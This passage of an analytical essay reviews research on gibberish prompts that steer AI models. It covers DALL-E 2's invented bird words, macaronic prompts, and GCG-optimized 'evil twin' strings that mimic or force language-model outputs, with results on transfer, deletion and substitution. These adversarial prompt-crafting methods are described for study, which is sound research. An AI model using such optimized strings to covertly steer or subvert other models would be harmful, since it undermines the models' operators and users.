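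To see the effect of selection, suppose that one garbled caption in 20 produces pictures that fit its original prompt by chance. Someone who tries 40 captions will find two such cases on average, and has an 87% chance of finding at least one. The one-in-20 rate is invented. Daras and Dimakis do not say how many strings they tried, so readers cannot work out how many successes to expect from luck.

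A hand-picked case can still establish that something exists. If one string repeatedly produces images of birds, as even a sceptic found, then a model can respond consistently to a word that nobody uses. But one case doesn't show how common such strings are, or that they belong to a vocabulary. Showing a vocabulary would require many strings that keep their meanings in new combinations.

### Pieces of bird names

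When pressed, Hilton offered a second guess, that "Apoploe vesrreaitais" looks like the Latin name of a species. Millière (2022) made this idea more specific in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*. Like a language model, DALL-E 2 splits unfamiliar words into tokens. "Apoploe" begins with the first three letters of Apodidae (swifts) followed by the first three of Ploceidae (weavers), both bird families, and according to Millière it shares initial tokens with both names. He suggested that this overlap explains at least part of the link to birds.

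If he is right, the string supports the noisy-language reading, since its content would come from pieces of real names that appear in captions of bird photographs. Daras and Dimakis had looked for misspelled words from other languages and found none, but they could easily have missed fragments of scientific names. Still, the explanation came after the fact, and short openings such as "apo" also occur in words that have nothing to do with birds. An obvious test would be to replace the first few letters and see whether the birds disappear, but Millière did not report doing this.

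Millière did show that fragments of real words can be enough to prompt an image of a chosen subject. He joined pieces of the words for "birds" in four languages (Italian *uccelli*, French *oiseaux*, German *Vögel* and Spanish *pájaros*) into "uccoisegeljaros", and DALL-E 2 generated images of birds. He called this macaronic prompting, after the old term for text that mixes languages. The same method produced "farpapmaripterling" for butterflies, "coniglapkaninc" for rabbits and "feuerpompbomber" for firefighters. Because Millière chose each subject before building the word, these examples leave less room for reading a meaning into the pictures afterwards. But they are also hand-picked, and he does not report how many invented words failed.

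The pieces did not have to match the model's tokens. "Voiscellpajaraux" and "oisvogajaro" split the same four words in other places and worked just as well. A theory in which the model looks up each token separately would not predict this. The model seems able to combine fragments into something close to the original words, much as a reader can make out a badly misspelled word.

Some of Millière's invented words contain no meaningful piece of any particular word and only resemble a certain kind of word. He called this evocative prompting. Pseudo-Latin names in the style of biological species produced organisms, and "vacyloraxin" produced pictures that suited the name of a medicine. "Woldenbüchel" produced a German or Austrian village, and "Valtorigiano" an old Italian town. Pseudo-Latin with English roots gave more control. For example, "cutiosus adorablensis" produced cute mammals, and "flyosus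 wingensis" produced flying insects. A word's appearance can supply a broad category, and fragments can narrow it down. "Apoploe vesrreaitais" could have worked in both ways, which would also fit the fact that it occasionally produced flying insects instead of birds.

Some of the words also worked on DALL-E mini, a smaller image generator that differs in architecture, training data and how it splits words. That counts against a code private to DALL-E 2 and suggests that both models learned from captions in several languages. Other words did not transfer. "Maripofarterling" produced butterflies on both models, but "farpapmaripterling", built from pieces of the same words for "butterfly", produced mushrooms on DALL-E mini. "Voiscellpajaraux" and "eidelucertlagarzard" (from words for "lizard") produced houses there.

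Millière suggested that the houses might count as a success for evocative words, because French-looking words had produced French-looking architecture. That may be so, but if a macaronic word that fails can always count as an evocative word that works, the account becomes very hard to refute. It would need a rule that predicts which of the two will happen before anyone sees the pictures, and Millière acknowledged that such predictions were difficult.

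### Is being close to "bird" the same as meaning it?

Daras and Dimakis had their own conjecture about how the bird string works. DALL-E 2 does not draw directly from the letters of a prompt. A text encoder first converts the prompt into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and another part of the system generates a picture from that. The encoder comes from CLIP, an OpenAI model that links text and images. *Schrödinger's Bat* (2022) summarizes its training. Given *N* pictures with their captions, one encoder turns each picture into a vector *v* and another turns each caption into a vector *t*. Training then raises the cosine similarity

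$$\text{sim}(t, v) = \frac{t \cdot v}{\|t\|\,\|v\|}$$

for the *N* matching pairs and lowers it for the *N*² − *N* mismatched ones. The similarity is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. Captions about birds therefore end up close to pictures of birds, and usually close to one another.

The vector for "Apoploe vesrreaitais" may lie close to the vector for "bird", though neither Daras and Dimakis nor Millière measured this. If it does, a private vocabulary isn't needed to explain the images. The encoder gives every string a vector, including "wltlttf", and some of these vectors will fall in regions from which the system draws something recognizable. Bach gave this explanation in 2022. He considered DALL-E 2's "secret words" to be random strings, different each time, some of which happen to point to consistent regions of the space. Millière's account is compatible with this,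 because shared fragments could put a particular string in the bird region.

Such closeness is arguably a kind of meaning, because the word "bird" also affects the picture only through the encoder's output. If a made-up string produces nearly the same output, the rest of the system can use it in the same ways as "bird", such as to draw a cartoon version.

However, the encoder processes the whole prompt at once, so a string's effect can change with the words around it. The word "bird" appears in many kinds of captions, so the encoder learned in training to handle it in many contexts. It had no such training for "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", and when Hilton added "3D render", the images apparently changed from bugs to sea creatures and rocks. The bird string gave more consistent results, but only in a handful of styles and with some drift.

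Closeness also brings in things that a phrase does not mean. In *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022) tested DALL-E 2 with controlled prompts, generating 12 images for each. When they used words with two senses, both senses appeared in about 80% of the images. For example, 11 of the 12 images for "A bat is flying over a baseball stadium" contained both the animal and a baseball bat. They then asked for "a tall, long-legged, long-necked bird and a construction site", which describes a crane without using the word. The images contained both the bird and construction cranes. The effect went away when they asked for "a bird and a construction site".

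Rassin and colleagues took this as a sign that the model maps the prompt into a space of concepts before it draws. If so, the space does contain something like content, but its concepts are not sharply separated. A prompt for a long-legged bird can also produce machinery, because the description is close to the word "crane", which can mean either the bird or the machine.

Image generators can also produce pictures from points between the encodings of two words. In *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation*, Matsuhira, Kastner and colleagues (2024) worked with Stable Diffusion, an open image generator that also uses a CLIP text encoder. They took pairs of nouns, such as "armour" and "spider", and generated ten images from the midpoint between the two encodings. For 62% of the pairs, at least two of the ten images contained both concepts,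 sometimes fused into one thing, such as an armoured spider, even though no prompt had described that combination. A made-up word whose fragments are associated with different concepts might be encoded at a similar in-between point and produce an equally definite picture.

### Tests with hundreds of invented words

Later researchers avoided the selection problem by generating invented words according to a rule and counting the results for all of them. In *Kiki or Bouba?*, Alper and Averbuch-Elor (2023) built on the well-known psychological finding that most people match the name "kiki" to a spiky shape and "bouba" to a round one. They made 648 words, half from letters with sharp associations ("kitaki") and half from letters with round ones ("bodubo"), and had Stable Diffusion draw objects using each word as the name of a shape. They used CLIP to score the pictures against adjectives such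 as "spiky" and "plump". In a random pair of one sharp and one round word, the sharp word's pictures scored as spikier about 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Stable Diffusion and the scoring method both rely on CLIP, so a check with people matters. Participants who saw pairs of pictures matched "kiki" and "bouba" correctly 73% of the time, and the other invented words 55% of the time. The effect exists, but people could barely see it for most of the words. Alper and Averbuch-Elor attribute it to correlations between letters and shapes in the training captions. These correlations come from ordinary language and are far too weak to spell out a request.

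Not all other models have this trace. *What does Kiki look like?*, a 2024 follow-up, reversed the task by having models name curved and jagged shapes. CLIP's choices went in the expected direction. BLIP2, another model that links text and images, preferred the same type of syllable for every shape. GPT-4o produced "nohmoh" in 25 of 33 trials, 12 times for jagged shapes and 13 for curved ones.

*Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Fraser, 2026) measured how consistently an image generator draws a made-up word. Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew 16 pictures for each of 354 strings. A string's score is the share of its pictures whose closest match, among all 5,664, is another picture from the same string. The main group of strings combined word parts that occur in English words of related meaning, such as "cr-" in "crash" and "crush".

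| Kind of string | Number | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful word parts ("snudgeoid") | 200 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Random but pronounceable ("diwoz") | 100 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Consonants only ("nkblq") | 50 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Three real words and "crungus" | 4 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

If closest matches were random, the score would be about 0.003, because only 15 of the other 5,663 pictures come from the same string. Even the consonant strings average far above that, so the result for "wltlttf" was not just chance. But at least half of the consonant strings scored zero, so much of this nonsense does not lead to a consistent picture.

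Meaningful parts clearly help, but it is less clear that the sound clusters do. Seven words in the main group had perfect scores, and Fraser excluded four of them because they had identifiable sources. These included "skogum", which produced forests (*skog* is Swedish for "forest"), and "crashor", which contains "crash". Yet Fraser counted "crashax" (dune buggies) and "broomix" (a cartoon character in the style of *Asterix*) as new creations, although they contain "crash" and "broom". The third word that Fraser kept, "snudgeoid", produced humanoid robots and has the same ending as "android". The rule for building the words excluded complete English words but allowed words that contained one, so embedded words may account for part of the higher average. These results favour the explanation that the made-up words work through traces of real language rather than a private code.

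A consistent picture may also have nothing to do with the particular string. In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2025) entered 130 prompts into Midjourney, a commercial image generator, to study what it does with prompts it does not recognize. The prompts included made-up names, corrupted words, web addresses, and words in Finnish and Tagalog. They found ten pictures that kept coming back for unrelated prompts, including one of a woman with a bird on her head in place of a hat. Random strings of characters also often triggered such default images.

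Birds are among the most common motifs in these defaults, so DALL-E 2 may have drawn birds for "Apoploe vesrreaitais", the most famous example, simply because it could not interpret the phrase. The changes of style do not rule this out, because Midjourney's default motifs also persisted under requests for cubism or oil paint. However, DALL-E 2 produced food, snails or architecture for other gibberish, so birds were not its only fallback. Counting birds across many other nonsense strings on the same model could have tested this explanation, but Daras and Dimakis published no such count.

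Image generators have thus continued to respond consistently to made-up words since DALL-E 2, at least up to Midjourney 6.1, though Midjourney's responses are often defaults shared by many prompts. Fraser's 2026 results cover an older model but not successors such as SDXL, Flux or DALL-E 3. No controlled test of the bird string on a newer image generator seems to have appeared. Such a test would now be harder because, as Simonen and colleagues mention, some commercial systems rewrite the prompt before generating an image. If a language model does the rewriting and interprets "Apoploe vesrreaitais" as a species of bird, the image generator will receive the word "bird".

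## Experiments that match the outputs of a natural prompt

Daras and Dimakis could not check what "Apoploe vesrreaitais" meant, because nobody had given it a meaning in advance. Melamed and colleagues instead started from 100 ordinary requests and searched for a gibberish string that would produce similar outputs to each, so they could compare every string with a known request. They published the results for all 100, including the requests for which the search failed.

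### How the search finds a twin

The requests came from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers for training chat models. The procedure for each request had four steps:

1. Vicuna-7B wrote 100 outputs in response to the request.
2. GPT-4 read the outputs and suggested five short prompts that might have produced them. The researchers drew one of the five at random.
3. GCG swapped tokens to make the 100 outputs as probable as possible. It started either from GPT-4's guess (the warm start) or from arbitrary tokens (the cold start).
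4. The researchers estimated the KL divergence from the original request *p\** to the resulting string *p*.

The estimate is a difference between two averages over the sampled outputs *d*₁ to *d*₁₀₀:

$$\hat{d}_{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} \log P(d_i \mid p^*) \;-\; \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} \log P(d_i \mid p)$$

The first average is the same for every *p*, so the search only has to raise the second. Suppose the outputs have an average log-probability of −150 after the request and −156 after the current string. The divergence is then 6. A swap that raises −156 to −155 lowers the divergence to 5, and the search can detect this improvement without computing the −150.

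### What a divergence of 4.4 means

For the prompt "Describe the star formation process.", the twin had a divergence of 4.4, and GPT-4's guess, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", had a divergence of 16.3. With natural logarithms, a typical answer to the original prompt is about 81 times less probable after the twin (e⁴·⁴ ≈ 81) and about 12 million times less probable after GPT-4's guess.

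The twin is much closer to the English request than the question is, but its divergence of 4.4 is not close to zero. Someone who saw one answer to the English request and could calculate its probability under both prompts would typically have odds of about 81 to 1 that it came from the request and not from the twin. Melamed and colleagues chose KL divergence partly because it limits the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two prompts give to any set of outputs. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most √(KL/2). For a divergence of 4.4, that limit is about 1.5, which is uninformative because the distance can never exceed 1.

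These divergences are for whole answers, and the paper does not give the answers' length. If they were 100 tokens long, the divergence per token would be 0.044 for the twin and 0.163 for GPT-4's question, so the average token would be about 4% less probable after the twin than after the request, and 15% less probable after the question. The differences are probably larger at the start of an answer, where the prompt matters most. If Vicuna tends to open with "Star formation is" after the request and with "New stars form" after the question, those few words could account for much of the 16.3.

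GPT-4's question may therefore have lost because of its wording and not because it asked for something different. Other results in the paper support this:

| Original request | GPT-4's guess | Divergence of the guess | Divergence after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the star formation process. | What leads to the creation of new stars? | 16.3 | 4.4 |
| Suggest an interesting book to read. | A request for an inspiring book about starting a business | 27.4 | 2.5 |
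| What is the most efficient way of sharing data between two computers? | The same question, with "to share" in place of "of sharing" | 9.3 | 6.7 |
| How does Newton's Second Law of Motion apply to a rocking chair? | Describe Newton's Second Law of Motion. | 2.8 | 1.7 |

Changing "of sharing" to "to share" doesn't change the question's meaning, but it produces a divergence of 9.3, more than twice that of the star twin. Dropping the rocking chair changes the meaning a good deal but produces a divergence of only 2.8. The search then reduced the divergence to 1.7 with a string that includes "Newton's Second" but nothing recognizable about a chair. Vicuna presumably starts by stating the law in either case, and the sampled outputs may have ended before they reached the chair.

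If the outputs were short, many different prompts could have matched them. Wenliang and colleagues found that, for their coin-flip predictors, more prompts scored almost as well as the best one when the sequences to be predicted were shorter.

### Fluent guesses against gibberish

Over all 100 requests, Melamed and colleagues counted how often one method's string had a lower divergence than another's:

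| Search method | Beat GPT-4's guess | Beat the ordinary warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Cold start | 54% | 10% |
| Warm start | 92% | – |
| Warm start with a fluency penalty | 81% | 30% |
| Warm start with common English tokens only | 94% | 56% |

The warm start's 92% is less impressive than it looks, because the search begins at GPT-4's guess and any improvement counts as a win. The cold start's 54% is more surprising. Without that advantage, its jumbles of fragments matched the outputs about as well as the fluent English that GPT-4 wrote when given those outputs.

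GPT-4's guesses could have been a stronger baseline, however. The researchers asked GPT-4 to guess a prompt that might have produced the outputs, not to find the one that makes them most probable, and they used a random guess from each set of five instead of the best one. For "When were atomic weapons first used?", one guess had a divergence of 28.3 and another had 6.3. The cold start reached 7.5, so it easily beat the first guess but would have lost to the second.

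Smaller experiments on Phi-2, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2B, using requests about writing code, gave results similar to those on Vicuna, so the search does not depend on something peculiar to that model.

### Where the English words come from

The warm start leaves English words in the final strings. The guess with the divergence of 28.3 included the phrase "the first ever atomic bombing in Hiroshima in 1945". The search turned it into a string with a divergence of 4.4 that still contains "first ever atomic", "iroshima" and "19". The original question does not mention Hiroshima, so these pieces must come from the guess or the answers. "Of" and "stars" in the star twin also appear in GPT-4's question, in the same order, and may be left over from it.

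The search also adds suitable words that were missing from GPT-4's guess, using only the sampled outputs as evidence of the original prompt. In the request for a book, GPT-4 guessed "an inspiring book for starting up a business". The search removed the mention of a business and replaced "inspiring" with "interesting", the word in the original request. For "Name three molecules found in air", GPT-4's guess left out the number, and the search added "Three".

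Even cold starts produce recognizable words. The cold-start string for the question about atomic weapons, produced without GPT-4, includes "Cuando" (Spanish for "when"), "nuclear" and "использова" (most of the Russian word for "used"). Together, these words summarize the question fairly well in three languages.

These examples favour the noisy-language reading over a private code, but they don't show that Vicuna recovers a request from the prompt. Answers often repeat words from the question. If many of the outputs began with a phrase like "An interesting book is", putting "interesting" in the prompt would make them more probable even if Vicuna were only repeating the word.

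The failures also fit an explanation based on leftover words. One request was a problem about what fraction of a wall Heidi can paint in 9 minutes if the whole wall takes her 45. The cold start's string for it contained "Helen" but neither number, and had a divergence of 55.7. Its string for "Classify this statement: Dogs are better pets than cats." contained "species" and "love" but neither animal, and had a divergence of 35.5. The cold start did much better with "Suggest an interesting book to read." (5.0), which requires little beyond a topic and a type of answer. These few examples can't establish a pattern, but a fluent hidden language ought to be able to express "dogs" and "45" as easily as "book".

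### Making the twins more readable

Melamed and colleagues tried two ways to get readable strings. One was a fluency penalty, which raises the loss when the model assigns the string a low probability. They tested four penalty strengths, from 0.01 to 1, and found that more fluent strings matched the outputs less well. At 0.05, the strength they used for the main comparison, the penalized search beat the ordinary warm start on only 30% of requests.

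Many of the penalized strings were still hard to read. One for "Tell me a unique way to make tea." was "Tell Slo a differentasto up brewing tea interesting". These strings do not prove that good matches have to be unreadable, because GCG has trouble reaching fluent text by changing one token at a time (see the section on theory). Some of the best matches were fairly readable. The penalized string for the atomic weapons question, which had a divergence of only 0.7, contained "when atomic weapons", one unrelated fragment, and "used".

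The other method limited the search to tokens that are common in English text, which removed the Cyrillic letters and unusual symbols. The strings did at least as well as before, beating the ordinary warm start on 56% of requests. A gap this small could be luck, because each version of the search began from its own random guess. But if the exotic tokens carried content that nothing else could express, removing them should have made the strings noticeably worse. A private code could still use English fragments such as "bund", so the result is evidence only against a code that depends on exotic tokens.

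### Transfer to other models

To test transfer, Melamed and colleagues gave the 100 warm-start strings from Vicuna-7B to other models. GPT-4 scored each response 1 if it did not answer the original request at all, 2 if it got the general idea, and 3 if it answered faithfully.

| Model | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B (source of the strings) | 7 | 22 | 71 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 7 | 28 | 64 |
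| Mistral Small | 21 | 12 | 67 |
| Gemini Pro | 17 | 8 | 75 |
| GPT-4 | 31 | 7 | 62 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 38 | 8 | 54 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 59 | 5 | 36 |

Gemini Pro got slightly more top scores than Vicuna, even though the search had tailored the strings to Vicuna. This makes sense if the strings are garbled requests, which a more capable model should be better at working out, but not if they are a code private to Vicuna. Gemini, GPT-4 and the Claude models also got few middling scores. They may have either understood a string or replied that they could not make sense of it, but the paper does not classify the failures.

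*Prompts to Large Language Models Have Evil Twins*, an announcement from George Washington University, where most of the team worked, suggests that transfer may point to a higher-level representation of prompts that different models share. The result can be explained without one. All the strings began as English guesses, and any competent chat model that receives "aerate soil" among some gibberish will probably explain how to aerate soil. The obvious control would be to send only the intact English words and count how many get top scores. Testing the cold-start strings would also have helped. GPT-4 wrote the guesses, judged the responses and was itself one of the models tested.

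A second experiment did use cold starts. It involved Pythia, a family of base models that differ in size but learned from the same data in the same order. The researchers searched for twins of 100 sentences on models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, then measured each string's divergence on the other models. These are the averages for three of the seven sizes:

| Model used for the search | Tested on 70M | Tested on 1B | Tested on 6.9B |
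|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 13.3 | 26.8 | 28.5 |
| 1B | 17.0 | 18.1 | 21.6 |
| 6.9B | 18.0 | 22.7 | 19.7 |

Melamed and colleagues compared each string's divergence on the new model with its divergence on the model it came from. By that measure, strings from large models transfer very well to small ones. Strings from the 6.9B model have a lower divergence on the 70M model (18.0) than on the 6.9B model itself (19.7).

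But divergences tend to be lower on the small models, whichever model the strings came from. A fairer comparison is with strings the search found on the receiving model. On the 70M model, strings from the 6.9B model have a divergence 35% higher than the 70M model's own strings. On the 6.9B model, strings from the 70M model have a divergence 44% higher than the 6.9B model's own. This comparison removes most of the advantage of large models. The experiment also lacks scores for unrelated strings, so a divergence of 28.5 could represent weak transfer or none.

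Melamed and colleagues ran these searches on models with at most about 7 billion parameters, and the commercial models in the transfer test are now more than two years old. Later researchers have mostly studied different questions. Rakotonirina and colleagues examined strings from six models of different sizes and families, but each string had to produce one particular continuation rather than match the whole range of answers to a request.

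*Spurious Prompts* (2026) studies system prompts, the standing instructions that a chat model receives before a user's question. Its recipe calls for prompts that are 65–80% gibberish, with only the English needed to make the model answer in the right format. Because the recipe requires the gibberish and deliberately leaves the working parts in English, the success of these prompts is weak evidence about whether a search discovers hidden content.

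### Forcing a single text

Cherepanova and Zou set their search a different task. Each string had to make the model write one fixed text. They used 20-token strings, started from a row of exclamation marks, and ran the search for 1,000 rounds. A string succeeded if the model's output included the target word for word when the program always chose the most probable next token. These are the success rates for three kinds of harmless text, with 200 targets of each kind:

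| Model | Openings of Wikipedia articles | News headlines | First sentences of work emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 66% | 40% | 35% |
| Vicuna 13B | 71% | 44% | 35% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 29% | 20% |
| Llama 2 13B | 30% | 13% | 13% |

Short targets were much easier to force than long ones, and random tokens were almost impossible (see the section on theory). Cherepanova and Zou found that the kinds of text that were harder to force were also less predictable for the models on average, although there was no clear trend for individual texts. Lengthening the gibberish prompt from 20 to 30 tokens raised success on Llama 2 7B from 40% to 67% for Wikipedia and from 29% to 47% for headlines.

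In a test on 60 short texts with facts about Harry Potter, the search succeeded for 66% of them on Llama 2 7B, but for only 36% on a version that other researchers had trained to forget the books. The strings seem to draw out text that the model is already likely to write.

The strings often contain clues to the subject. The string for "Hennepin Avenue is a major street in Minneapolis, Minnesota, United States." includes "wiki", "hen", "Road in" and "Minnesota". The search started from exclamation marks, so these cannot be left over from an initial guess in English. Strings for Wikipedia targets often included "wiki" or "Wikipedia", words that never appeared in the targets. These words identify the kind of document in which such a sentence would occur, as we would expect if the string works as context for prediction.

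On average the strings shared only about two tokens with their targets, and strings that shared more were not significantly more likely to succeed. This count includes only identical tokens, so it misses a lot, such as "Road" for "street" or words in other languages. The result therefore seems to be only weak evidence against the idea that leftover words explain the strings' success.

Some outputs continue past the target into text that the search did not optimize for. One string made Llama 2 7B write the target headline about a police search in the Canadian city of Regina. The model then added, "The above code is a Markdown code that generates a title". It described the headline as the result of computer code, which a model would be unlikely to do after a plain request for a headline. In another case, a string containing "Steophib" made Vicuna write the target sentence about a genus of worms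 and then give their common name as "stophibian".

### How easily the strings break

Cherepanova and Zou also made small changes to successful strings. Deleting or replacing one token stopped more than 70% of them from producing the target, and changing two or more stopped over 90%. Rearranging four tokens stopped over 95%. Removing all the punctuation from the Llama 2 strings stopped 97%, even though this left words such as "Minnesota" in place.

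Keywords alone therefore do not usually produce the exact sentence. The punctuation may help by making the string look like the code or markup around a Wikipedia article, or it may happen to shift the scores toward that sentence. Either way, these strings do not seem to be robust messages, because ordinary requests usually still work when a comma is missing.

The test, though, counts an output with one different word as a failure even if its subject is right. One original string, for a sentence about a Russian album called *Moskva*, failed because Vicuna reproduced the sentence up to the word "Russian" and then named a different band. Under the same rule, the English instruction "Repeat this sentence" would fail if someone deleted a word from the sentence. The results show that the exact wording of an output is easily lost, but they don't show how much of the topic survives.

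### Why one text is weaker evidence than many

To force a model to output one text, a string only has to make each token of that text more probable than any other token at that position. Suppose a model answers "Name a planet" with "Mars" half the time and "Venus" half the time. A string that yields "Mars" 98% of the time and "Venus" 2% of the time passes the single-text test for "Mars", but its divergence from the request is about 1.27 because it makes "Venus" far too rare. "Name the red planet" would also pass the single-text test, although it is a different request.

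Matching many outputs rules out such cases, because a lucky opening that leads to only one answer isn't enough. A close match to a hundred varied answers is therefore better evidence that the string captures something general, such as a topic and a type of task.

A low divergence is still not evidence that the string has the same content as the request. Suppose a model always answers both "What is 2 + 2?" and "What is 3 + 1?" with just "4". The estimated divergence between the two questions would be close to zero, even though they contain different numbers. The model's answers would differ if the user then asked, "Which numbers did I ask you to add?" But the divergence gives almost no weight to such a follow-up, because it averages over texts that the model itself is likely to write, and the model would hardly ever write that question in place of an answer.

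If the model gave every possible text exactly the same probability after the string as after the natural prompt, that would be much stronger evidence. The rules of probability imply that the model would then also behave identically after any follow-up text that it had some chance of producing. The string could therefore replace the request in later tasks, which would support the message reading but would not show whether the content was in a private code or in leftovers of ordinary language. A sample of 100 outputs cannot come close to establishing this equality, even if the measured divergence is zero.

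A prompt doesn't need to contain words to closely match the outputs of a natural request. In a side experiment on one request, Melamed and colleagues optimized a soft prompt, which is made of vectors instead of tokens. As they increased the number of sampled outputs, the soft prompt's divergence from the request shrank towards zero, meaning that both led to nearly the same outputs. The result doesn't show whether the model recovered a request from the soft prompt or arrived at the answers by another route.

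Two prompts can also have the same content and still leave a model in different internal states, so finding such a difference does not show that their content differs. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) describes tests with pairs of prompts that had the same correct answer and differed only in a separator, such as an arrow or a colon between an English word and its French translation. Although the arrow and the colon do the same job, the internal states at the separator remained measurably different from the first layer to the last in all three models tested.

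## Experiments that delete, replace and reorder tokens

A close match in output does not show which tokens in the string produced it, so researchers have tried editing finished strings and running the model again. If the strings are noisy language, the recognizable words should matter most, and removing the filler should have little effect. If they are a private code, the odd tokens should matter too, and each should have a fairly consistent effect.

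The most detailed study is *Evil twins are not that evil*, in which Rakotonirina and colleagues analyzed 208 ten-token strings for Pythia-6.9B, a base model. Each string makes Pythia produce the same continuation that it gives for a Wikipedia passage. The passages were about 39 tokens long on average, and the continuations eight. The researchers left out continuations that resembled the real article, since the model might have memorized them.

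### Deleting tokens

Rakotonirina and colleagues took 208 strings and tried deleting each token in turn, keeping a shorter string only if it produced exactly the same continuation. They repeated this until every further deletion changed the output. This shortened 73% of the strings, by 2.6 tokens on average, and removed about a fifth of all the tokens in the 208 strings.

The string for the sentence about a film that is "a mess" lost five of its ten tokens, including "proper", "SP" and "184", leaving "pulls Ryan critics embry" and an opening quotation mark. "Critics" and the quotation mark suit a film review. "Pulls" and "embry" have no obvious connection with one, but they were also necessary for the string to work on Pythia.

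Digits, punctuation, code fragments and unusual characters made up 47% of the deleted tokens and 24% of those that had to stay. Some of the gibberish, though just a fifth of the tokens, is therefore padding, as the noisy-language reading predicts. The padding is probably there only because the search had to fill ten slots.

These results agree quite well with those of Cherepanova and Zou, who broke more than 70% of their strings by deleting a single token. Cherepanova and Zou deleted tokens at random, whereas Rakotonirina and colleagues looked for dispensable ones. If a fifth of the tokens are dispensable, deleting one at random should break about 80% of the strings.

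The amount of padding varies between models. Rakotonirina and colleagues repeated the test on two more Pythia models and on OLMo, another family of open models:

| Model | Strings tested | Strings that could be shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,473 | 60% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 208 | 73% |
| Pythia-12B | 129 | 86% |
| OLMo-1B | 500 | 60% |
| OLMo-7B | 115 | 60% |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | 104 | 27% |

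OLMo-7B-Instruct is the only instruction-tuned model in the table, and its strings had by far the least padding, so results from base models may not apply to chat models such as Vicuna.

### The last token

Rakotonirina and colleagues could almost never delete the last token of a string without changing the output. That token often leads naturally into the output. One string ends in "intuitive", and the model continues with "understanding of the human condition." Another contains "throne" and ends in "pursuing Somerset where", and the model continues with "he was arrested and imprisoned in the Tower of London."

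To check this more systematically, they looked up pairs of neighbouring tokens in the Pile, the text Pythia was trained on. Most pairs inside the strings never occur there, but the pair at the join, the string's last token and the output's first, is about as common as pairs in ordinary text.

This result fits the conditioning reading well, because a word like "where" makes a clause likely to follow, whatever the subject. But "where" cannot explain the Tower of London. That presumably depends on "throne" and "Somerset", which contribute the subject as the noisy-language reading describes.

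The pattern also appears in BERT, a model that reads the text on both sides of a blank. *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues, 2023) had models fill in a missing fact, such as a person's place of birth. It used AutoPrompt, the forerunner of GCG, to find five-token prompts that went between the person's name and the blank. Deleting the token next to the blank reduced BERT's accuracy far more than deleting any other.

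More recent strings also sometimes end with a revealing word. In the trivia experiment by Nando Tezoh and colleagues, the string plain GCG produced for the racing driver Sebastian Vettel includes "Plantae", "Batman" and some code, and ends with "driver".

### Replacing tokens

Rakotonirina and colleagues then took the shortened strings and replaced each remaining token, one at a time, with each of the 10,000 most common tokens in the Pile. About 76% of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged. The average number of substitutes was 303 and the median was 15, so a minority of tokens had a great many.

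The paper calls tokens with few substitutes "key tokens", and their substitutes tend to be related to the original token. For example, "Iran" could replace "Tehran", and "Irish" could replace "Ireland". Some substitutes are more loosely related, such as "then" for "before", or "meeting", "leaving" and "remaining" for "forming".

Other tokens are fillers, which can be replaced by hundreds of unrelated tokens, often numbers, word fragments or common surnames such as "Smith" and "Moore". Still, deleting a filler changes the output. Rakotonirina and colleagues suggest that some strings need a number, but any number will do. Another possibility is that a filler keeps other tokens in place, since deleting it moves everything before it one position closer to the output.

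Word-like tokens had a median of 9 substitutes, compared with 73.5 for non-linguistic tokens such as digits and symbols. This favours the noisy-language reading, because symbols that carried a code should be at least as hard to replace as the words. But 45% of the non-linguistic tokens had no more than 50 substitutes among the 10,000 candidates, so many of them have a fairly specific effect that their ordinary use doesn't explain. This could come from a private code or from a chance combination of tokens that pushes the model's scores in the right direction.

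People can often guess which tokens matter. The four researchers labelled tokens as important or unimportant after seeing both the string and its continuation. The tokens they labelled important had a median of 2 substitutes, while the unimportant ones had 35 according to the paper's table and 15 according to its text. On a sample of 50 tokens, all four agreed 63% of the time, compared with 12.5% if they had each tossed a coin. However, seeing the continuation made related tokens easier to spot, such as "critics" in a string that leads to a sentence about a film. The result shows that the strings make some sense in hindsight, but not that people could read them without the continuation.

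### Replacements that change one part of the output

Some replacements change the output in understandable ways. The string "stylish 1876 painting escaped creditors Anne decides" leads to "to sell it to pay off her debts." When the researchers replaced "Anne" with "Im", the output became "to sell it to a wealthy collector." When they replaced "creditors" with a pair of brackets, it became "to take a break from her work and go for a walk." The mention of debts evidently came from "creditors", although replacing that word also removed the sale.

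In the clearest example, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changes the model's output from "Arizona" to "Canada", even though the surrounding words are fragments such as "fecture" and "Latinoamous". "Canada" appears nowhere in the string, so the model must be using a learned association between Toronto and Canada. The word "Toronto" keeps its ordinary meaning among gibberish, as the noisy-language reading predicts.

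After the model has written "making it the largest city in", the next words should name a place, and "Toronto" is the obvious clue. Almost any text containing "Toronto" might have the same effect at that point, so the effect doesn't show that the whole string works like a sentence.

Rakotonirina and colleagues also looked for a general tendency among all the replacements that changed exactly one word of the output, about 3% of the total. For each one, they used FastText, a program that estimates how similar words are in meaning, to compare the tokens in the string with the old and new output words. In the Phoenix example, "Phoenix" should be closer to "Arizona", and "Toronto" closer to "Canada".

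The original token was closer to the new output word than to the old one in 48% of cases, and the replacement was in 59%. If replacements had no systematic relation to the changes they caused, both figures should be about 50%, so the tendency is noticeable but weak. The result would be about the same if a fifth of the replacements worked like "Toronto" and the rest had nothing to do with the new word. The relation is even weaker for the original tokens, which were closer to the old word they had supposedly helped to produce in only 52% of cases.

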